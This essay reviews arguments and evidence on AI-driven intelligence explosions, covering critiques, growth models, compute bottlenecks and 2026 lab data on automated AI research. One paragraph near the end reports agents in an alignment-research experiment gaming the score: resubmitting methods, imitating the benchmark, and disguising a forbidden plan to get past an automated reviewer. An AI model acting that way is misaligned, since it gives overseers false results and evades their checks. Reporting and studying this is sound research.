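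Readers in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion raised a similar objection. If more data or cheap hardware would greatly improve a system, its developers would probably have used them on the way to human-level intelligence, and each provides only a one-time gain. Language models have followed this pattern, since developers trained them on much of the public internet long before they could help with research. One reader also noted that a last missing insight could turn up in any engineering project, so this possibility is not unique to AI.

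### Thorstad's general case

Besides criticising Chalmers and Bostrom, Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that intelligence will grow explosively. He says these reasons put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks it will. The first is that the claim of explosive growth is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. Showing that decades of very rapid growth are physically possible, or that nothing we know rules them out, is not enough.

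Thorstad argues next that good ideas become harder to find as more of them are found. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad concedes that AI might cope better than people with one cause, the growing amount researchers must learn before they can contribute. But he thinks the main cause lies in the problems themselves, so machines would face it too.

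His remaining reasons are that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, that physical limits will rule out some routes, and that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. For the last reason, he relies on a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains.

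These reasons are not equally strong. Growth could accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, because an automated workforce might grow faster than the difficulty does. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include this difficulty. He is right that even a slow decline in returns adds up over many rounds, but in those models the outcome depends on whether the workforce or the difficulty grows faster.

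Whether gains look linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so linear gains in rating also count as exponential gains. A reader in *Superintelligence 6* raised a similar question about weather forecasting, asking whether a computer that can forecast a few days further ahead is more intelligent by a fixed amount or by some multiple. Small errors in a forecast grow roughly exponentially, so each extra day requires much more accurate measurements and calculations.

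Thorstad replies that supporters may choose another measure, but they must show that it has grown exponentially and explain why growth on that measure would bring the powers they expect. This demand is fair, because a millionfold rise in a system's intelligence on some scale doesn't support the argument if the system is only modestly better at designing AI. But critics also need a suitable measure before they can say that intelligence has grown linearly.

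Thorstad called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible" in the abstract of a 2022 working paper, but "undersupported" in the abstract of the published version. The second, weaker claim implies that people should not be confident of an explosion, whereas the first implies that they should be fairly confident there won't be one. Thorstad's criticisms of Chalmers and Bostrom establish the weaker claim, but the stronger one depends on his five reasons. Even in the published paper, he says it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false.

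### A hyperbola that failed

Supporters could avoid many of these problems by fitting a curve to a long record and letting the data decide the exponent. Von Foerster and his colleagues did this in their 1960 model of world population, using estimates that covered almost two thousand years. Their formula, with N in billions of people and t in years, was:

N = 179 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero on 13 November 2026, when the formula gives an infinite population. The table compares the formula with Thorstad's figures for 1900 and 1975 and with rounded United Nations estimates for the other years.

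| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For thirty years after publication, the real population was higher than the formula predicted, so a critic who checked in 1975 would have found the forecast too low. By the start of October 2026, the formula gave about 1.4 trillion people, while the world had a little over 8 billion.

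There was a plausible mechanism behind the formula's fit. More people have more ideas, which improve technology, and better technology feeds more people, so the population grows faster as it gets larger. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the size of the population. That gives a growth exponent of 2, almost exactly what von Foerster's formula implies.

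The mechanism stopped working when people no longer had more children as they grew richer. As incomes, education and access to contraception improved, families became smaller. Population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. Neither famine nor lack of space was the main cause of the slowdown. The formula would have failed anyway, because from about 2002 it required growth of more than 4% a year, which is about as fast as any country's population has grown through births alone.

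This history weakens one defence of hyperbolic models, that they can be right about most of the rise even if they fail before the date at which they predict an infinite value. Population growth began to slow within a decade of von Foerster's paper, and the population has less than tripled since 1960, so the model failed before its curve became steep.

An AI version of the mechanism could also break, for example if companies used their extra computing capacity to serve customers instead of doing research. But a supporter could argue that automation might restore the link between wealth and the number of researchers, which broke in the twentieth century. Wealth stopped producing more human researchers because people chose to have fewer children, whereas companies can turn money into more AI researchers by buying chips. The outcome depends on how companies spend their money and on what else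 research requires, so fitting a curve to past population can't settle the question.

The historian Henry Adams forecast infinity in the 2020s before von Foerster did. He derived a "law of acceleration" for technology from the doubling rate of coal extraction and later applied it to thought. In 1909, according to Fisher and Severini, he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

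### Who has the burden of proof

Hall placed the burden of proof on critics, while Thorstad places it on supporters. Thorstad uses "extraordinary claim" to mean one with a low prior probability, so that it is unlikely before anyone looks at the specific evidence. The dispute is then about which prior probability to start from, and people who agree about the evidence can still disagree about the conclusion. Suppose some evidence is ten times as likely to turn up if an explosion is coming as it is if none is coming. Someone who starts at 1% should rise to about 9%, while someone who starts at 20% should rise to about 71%.

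It is reasonable to assign a low initial probability to the claim that intelligence will grow explosively across many orders of magnitude, because few things have ever grown like that. But transistor counts rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, so very long runs of growth do happen in computing. The burden of argument also depends on how strong the claim is. Fisher and Severini find that it is formidable for strong transformationalists, who say the outcome is inevitable. It is much lighter for someone who gives an explosion a 10% chance.

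People who expect steady or slowing progress need evidence too. A forecast that AI will keep improving at today's pace is also an extrapolation, and in the economists' equation growth is exactly exponential only if the exponent is exactly 1. Thorstad gives reasons to expect a slowdown, but other sceptics rely on a trend. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* infers from the Earth's survival that every recursive process in the planet's history has met some limit before spiralling completely out of control, though it allows that AI could be the first exception.

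That inference has the same weakness as Kurzweil's, because it extrapolates from past cases without showing that the limits that stopped earlier processes would apply to this one. The record is also biased, since nobody would be here to describe a process that had destroyed the planet. And some processes changed the world before they reached a limit. The microbes that first produced oxygen through photosynthesis did not multiply forever, but they transformed the atmosphere.

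### Estimating the exponent

The best answer to the charge of circularity is to measure the exponent instead of choosing it. Eth and Davidson did this by comparing software progress with research effort in several fields, and so did the work that Chan and colleagues used. These models don't assume an explosion, because the measurements can count against one. The central estimate for computer chess was below the threshold for acceleration, and most of the ranges for AI software include values above and below it.

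They can still lack support, because the data come from human researchers over a limited stretch of progress. Thorstad's objection to the Turing comparison therefore applies to them as well, though with less force. A return measured across several doublings is much better evidence than the example of a single designer, but it does not show that the return will last for the next twenty doublings.

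The form of the equation is also an assumption. Most models make the pace of progress depend on a power of capability. Ord shows that in these models, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. But if the pace is proportional to A × log A, where A is capability, then capability grows faster than any exponential and does not reach infinity at any finite date.

Suppose, for example, that two technologies both start out growing at 100% a year. If the first grows at a pace proportional to A², where A is its level, it becomes infinite after exactly one year. If the second grows at a pace proportional to A × log A, and starts at the level whose natural logarithm is 1, it grows 5.6-fold in one year, about 600-fold in two and about 200-million-fold in three. Ord thinks the second equation could arise if each AI researcher contributed slightly more as the number of researchers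 grew. He considers the range of equations between exponential growth and a curve that becomes infinite to be narrow, and says that growth could easily fall outside it if researchers duplicate each other's work or run short of easy ideas.

Even when a model's exponent comes from data, the date at which its curve becomes infinite can therefore result from the choice of equation. This does little to weaken the claim that progress might accelerate, because the A × log A curve also accelerates, but it is a reason not to treat the date itself as a finding.

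### What philosophers think survives

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reviews philosophers' criticism of the idea. It concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that recursive self-improvement could credibly change the abilities of AI models enough, and quickly enough, to matter for safety.

These two judgements are compatible. In Bostrom's model with constant recalcitrance, growth never becomes hyperbolic and intelligence does not become infinite at any date, but the system still doubles its intelligence in less than a year and increases it a thousandfold in under fourteen years. Refuting the top row of that table does not refute the middle row, which needs its own evidence because constant returns are also an assumption.

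Thorstad argues against the extreme version, in which machines become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and says that weaker claims about economic growth deserve serious consideration. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that a rapidly improving system could take control of the world before anyone could respond. Thorstad explains that slower progress would give rivals more time to catch up and society more time to react. People who still expect a catastrophe would then have to show how less powerful systems could cause one, and why today's safety work would still apply to the technology of that time. He thinks such arguments improve on those that depend on an intelligence explosion, but are not yet detailed enough.

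## The view that feedback speeds progress up but does not run away

Some researchers accept that AI speeds up AI research, perhaps a great deal, but think that something outside the feedback loop limits the gain. They disagree about what the limit is, and the main candidates are the supply of good ideas, the compute for experiments, the time each round of research takes, and how readily companies and institutions use what the laboratories produce.

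On this view the feedback is real but too weak to sustain itself. Suppose each improvement in AI leads, through better research, to a further improvement half as large. One unit of improvement then brings another half, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two. Feedback doubles the effect of what people add from outside, such as staff and chips, but progress fades if they stop adding. If each improvement is nine-tenths as large as the last, the total is ten, so feedback that is just too weak to sustain itself could still look dramatic.

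### Harder ideas and more researchers

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they split technological growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

One of their cases was Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, so the growth rate stayed roughly constant. Bloom and his colleagues estimated how many researchers semiconductor companies' research spending could have hired by dividing it by the wages of highly skilled workers. That number rose 18-fold, the figure that Thorstad uses against Bostrom. Research productivity must therefore have fallen to about an eighteenth of its original level, a drop of nearly 7% a year. This calculation overstates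 the fall if a growing share of the spending went into features other than transistor density, but they also found declines in agriculture and medicine.

A falling yield per researcher does not rule out acceleration. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in that period, so the industry needed roughly 14% more researchers per doubling to maintain its pace. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, each doubling could have supplied up to 100% more of them, and progress would have sped up. For AI software, the estimates of r imply a much smaller margin.

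A larger workforce also helps only if it can find the harder ideas. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent optimising an algorithm to a robot picking apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, but sending it round the tree again adds very little.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found this pattern in a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible. Human contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each 1% speed-up had taken about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, much of it spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and let each spend up to $10,000. Cunningham and colleagues write that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off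 after a few thousand dollars.

That result comes from one small project, and METR calls its figure for human costs very uncertain. The result also concerns spending more on the same model. A better model might find harder ideas, and the loop could continue if each generation of AI found enough that the last one had missed.

### The slowest part of the process

If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous, the whole process is only ten times faster, because the last tenth takes as long as ever. More generally, if a share s of the work becomes m times faster, the speed-up is:

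1 / (1 − s + s/m)

When s is 0.9, making that part of the work ten times faster makes the whole 5.3 times faster, and making it a hundred times faster makes the whole 9.2 times faster. Most of the possible gain comes early, and further improvements in the same tasks add little.

The usual reply is that the last tenth can shrink too. If AI takes over nine-tenths of it, the limit on the speedup rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the share of research tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking as technology improves but never reaches zero. But the model covers only thinking and leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which may be the harder constraint.

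Researchers usually have to train a network to test a new training method. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs. A million automated researchers with the same number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

They could also use the wait to think harder about which experiments to run. In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how well one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a fixed stock of compute. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of compute limits progress to a maximum speed, however much labour is added. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that maximum, assuming that labour and compute start with equal weight.

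| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Maximum speed of progress, relative to today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | No maximum |

The nine-tenths example fits the same formula, with a σ of 0.5 and a weight of one-tenth on the part that does not speed up. The weights matter a lot, although Forethought treats them as less important than σ. At a σ of 0.71, raising the weight on compute from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the maximum speed from about 6 to 2.4, while lowering the weight to 0.3 raises it to about 20.

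Estimates from other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87. Writers at Epoch AI used a figure of 0.7 from American manufacturing to argue that a software explosion would not last long, but manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research.

### Can research labour replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. This gave 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that time. A company that shifts strongly towards an input when it gets cheaper can presumably substitute that input for others quite easily. On this reasoning, they estimated σ at 2.58.

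They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models kept growing, so each experiment became more expensive even as compute got cheaper. With the same data, they now estimated σ at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

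The two estimates have opposite consequences. If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates when r is above 1, which is the usual condition. If σ is below 1, the loop explodes only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the calculation that gave −0.10, this means assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, although that number was one of the two inputs they wanted to separate. The estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training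 runs also suggests that the assumed ratio was wrong. The error would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect compute to matter less in AI research than the economic estimates imply:

- More efficient algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, so the supply of experiments is not really fixed.
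- Economists measured the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could also become cleverer and faster. Eight AI researchers in one survey guessed, at the median, that progress would be six times faster if every colleague were as good as the best.
- Over longer periods, companies find ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and estimates of σ come out closer to 1. Fast automated researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.
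- The estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude.

A sceptic can answer that small experiments do not count, because some methods work only at large scale. Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run has fallen sharply over ten years. If such experiments were a true bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This is a good argument against a σ near zero, but it does not show that researchers could do without large experiments.

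Forethought settles on a σ between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited compute would hardly slow the early stages of an explosion but might well stop the later ones. The estimate relies partly on a judgement that unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up progress at least tenfold, and probably thirtyfold, which a sceptic could deny. Forethought defines a software explosion as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year without more hardware, and puts the chance of one at 10% to 40%.

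The 2026 papers left the question open. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI researchers might get round the bottleneck by extrapolating better from small experiments, or by using methods that need fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates inconclusive. They propose that companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

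Training compute could be a bottleneck as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that algorithmic progress in the main training stage cut compute needs 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this dependence on scale with an extreme case, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms:

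capability = min(A, T) × T

With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 1,000 does nothing until somebody buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues also offer the reply that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected ever more compute, and that with a fixed supply they would look for methods that suit small ones.

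### Work that has to happen in order

A laboratory with plenty of chips and ideas may still have to do some of its work in sequence. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and then start again, and extra staff would not let them run these rounds all at once.

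The standard research model allows for duplicated effort but has no such limit. Trammell adds "parallelization technology", the tools that let people or machines divide work, do it at the same time and combine the results. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many factory layouts at once and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Useful research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of coordinating them.

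If these tools improve as fast as the automated workforce grows, the standard result holds and the loop can explode. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, the explosion comes later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. So in Trammell's model, r above 1 is necessary but no longer sufficient for an explosion.

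Automated researchers do have an advantage in working together, because new copies need no training or introduction to the project and can share code and experimental records immediately. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time increase in the number that can usefully work together. He also thinks companies could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

He claims only that nobody has measured how much coordination matters, not that it will prevent or even delay an explosion. Researchers could start by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period and noting when the extra agents begin to duplicate each other's work.

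### How long each round takes

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord asks what it would take for capability to become infinite by a fixed date. Let f(A) be the pace of progress when capability is A. A small rise in capability, dA, then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times for every rise from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the total:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

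If the integral converges, its value is the time at which capability becomes infinite; otherwise capability never becomes infinite, however fast it grows. The table compares three cases in which A starts at 2 and first doubles after 12 months.

| Pace proportional to | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten together | First thousand together | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | 1,000 years | No finite total |
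| A log A | 7 months | 1.7 months | 3.5 years | 10 years | No finite total |
| A² | 6 months | 17 hours | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |

Growth at the rate A log A is the case mentioned earlier that outgrows every exponential without reaching infinity. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and the doubling time approaches zero, but too slowly for the times to add up to a finite total. The difference from growth at the rate A² is hard to see in the second doubling but is enormous by the tenth.

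All three equations treat progress as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of one round of this work the generation time. If it is fixed, there is no vertical asymptote, because only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

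Suppose, for example, that capability starts at 1 and each round adds the square of the current level. Capability would then rise to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and about 10.7 trillion, which would take three years if each round lasted six months. The continuous version of this rule reaches infinity in the time one round takes.

An asymptote becomes possible again if the rounds shorten quickly enough. If each takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's model, infinitely many fit into a finite period, and capability becomes infinite even if each round adds only one unit. Ord proves that an asymptote occurs if and only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one, so larger gains cannot compensate for rounds that shorten too slowly.

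Eth and Davidson argue that rounds could get shorter, because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past and could keep doing so. Ord agrees that AI might shorten the rounds substantially, but thinks it very unlikely that they could approach zero. A new generation of chip-making machines takes decades to develop, and a better pretraining method takes months. An agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but this improves only a small part of the system and would probably soon stop helping.

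If the rounds reach a minimum length and each still improves capability by the same proportion, growth becomes exponential again, but faster. Ord expects this phase to begin after AI has shortened the rounds and to end as capability approaches a ceiling. If each round doubles capability and AI cuts its length from a year to a month, for example, yearly growth rises from twofold to about 4,000-fold. A minimum round length is therefore a strong argument against the hyperbolic equation but a weak one against very rapid change.

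The result also makes an explosion harder to recognise. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would look like the start of a hyperbola, but capability would never become infinite if the pattern continued. Whether capability becomes infinite depends on the loop's entire future course, which no one can infer from measurements over a limited period. Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

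### How strong the feedback was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the whole loop. They assumed that researchers, AI agents and compute for experiments contribute to a single quantity of research effort. Under this assumption, the loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers is above 1.

The first is r, the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort were both tripling every year, which gives an r of 1.

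The second is how much capability rises with efficiency. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. Across past models, scores rose by about 6.5 points for each roughly 2.7-fold increase in training compute. They assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

The third number is how much extra research effort one more point of capability brings. The other two multiply to 6.5, so the third must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to meet the condition. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

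Nobody has measured that directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point. To reach 15% per point, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

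In the same model, feedback of this strength would roughly double the growth that comes from adding people and chips, but would not keep growth going if no more were added.

The result is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If research effort still only triples, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the observed 9%. But the 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure behind it very likely an overestimate, and it concerns the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. If staff account for a third of research spending, as another of their sources suggests, a fourfold gain in staff productivity adds only about 3% to research effort per point. With both the tenfold estimate and the 3% figure, the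 loop is again well below the threshold.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If AI had doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last 4, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last 4 points would have added about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is strengthening. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and that OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding rose 100-fold in six months.

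In a research note on an earlier version of the paper (METR, 2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list shortages of data, compute and experiments that might make an acceleration fade, but they do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Adoption outside the laboratory

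In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and the slow process in which people adopt those products and organisations change to make good use of them. They argue that this last process is the main limit on the pace of AI's effects on the world, because it moves only as fast as people and institutions can change.

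Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical comparison is electricity. Factory owners gained little at first by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because developers have to learn from real use and cannot safely rush it.

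A survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, fits this view. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

Slow adoption limits the research loop much less. An AI company can use a new model in its own research almost as soon as the model is ready, without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise. Cunningham and colleagues show that the loop needs only the narrow abilities that improve algorithms. AI progress could therefore accelerate on tasks with easily checked results, such as programming and mathematics, while the wider economy changed slowly.

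Narayanan and Kapoor also note that the number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but that it is unclear how much this has sped up progress, because researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. The field neglected neural networks for decades, for example. Automated researchers might do the same if they learned their judgement from the existing literature, although a company could assign some of them to unpopular ideas.

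Institutions can also slow the loop by limiting its supply of chips and electricity. AI companies pay for these with revenue and investment, which both eventually depend on customers finding the products useful. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If progress depends on ever more compute, such delays would slow it even in a laboratory that no longer needed human researchers.

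## How much AI research machines now do, and what still needs people

By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both publishing figures on how much of their research AI systems did, and neither company claimed it could do without human researchers. University researchers had also begun to test AI agents on research questions. These figures and tests are the most direct evidence on whether lacking understanding or a society keeps machines from taking over AI research.

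### What the laboratories report

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's new code in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines added to production code that Anthropic could trace to Claude. It is probably a little low, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining code came from other automatic tools.

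Engineers still direct this work and review the results. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because the figure measures the quantity of code, not its quality. The fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues used in their estimate comes from a poll of 130 research staff in March, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic report, warns that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

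In September, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). The top three levels are the relevant ones here.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task | Direct it closely |
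| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Supervise |
| AL5 | Finds a problem, decides what to do, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing |

Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so at least 64% was still at AL3, where people direct the AI closely.

Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, which are based on Slack messages and other internal records. Those models may have been too generous to Claude, and written records may leave out help that people gave in conversation. A constant bias would not explain the rise since February, but the index could exaggerate that rise, because a small improvement may be enough to move a task from "collaborates" to "leads". Outsiders may eventually be able to check the ratings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says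 Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to its own employees'.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. That figure measures running time, so an agent that spent all day on a dead end would count as much as one that solved its problem.

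OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded. Over about six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The agents completed the rest alone, and these made up an even smaller share of all the tasks they attempted. The figure counts brief corrections and rescues alike.

High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. People still set research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up or release a system. Some of that is a matter of authority, since a company may keep people in charge of a release even if a machine could decide well. Human involvement is therefore not always evidence that machines lack an ability.

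### Tasks with a clear score

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The rewritten code has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

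The comparison between models is more informative than the figure of 52. As Anthropic points out, the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, and it does not measure a speed-up of real training runs. METR's agents had much less success with the NanoGPT code, which people had already optimised heavily.

Researchers have also found ways to score work that is less mechanical than timing a program. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an AI safety problem, which was how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using a total of 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents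 designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried the approach on ten known faults in small language models. These included sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a literature survey, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. Then they posted the result on a shared forum and tried again.

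The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved results on every one. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. For each of the ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for wider testing also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original.

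For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research proposed ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the comparison was uneven, because the researchers had up to eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150. Some of its margin was probably luck, since the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

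A second experiment avoids most of these problems. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that the agents did not need a person to choose which idea to pursue. It does not show that they could have done without human ideas, because the agents in both groups had read the same human literature.

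Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 try to correct the behaviour of a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best of them brought the early version to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 worked directly to raise the audit score, whereas Anthropic's own training had broader aims. Sonnet 5 also could not invent new training methods, and it changed how the model behaved without making it more capable.

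An AI monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) for cheating, a count that leaves out any cheating it missed. In two-thirds of the flagged attempts, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated the benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the automated reviewer would approve it. None of the flagged attempts produced a method that the researchers reported as a winner.

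### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions with no score to improve. The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other asked for a way to detect when the data fed to a model for tables had changed in character.

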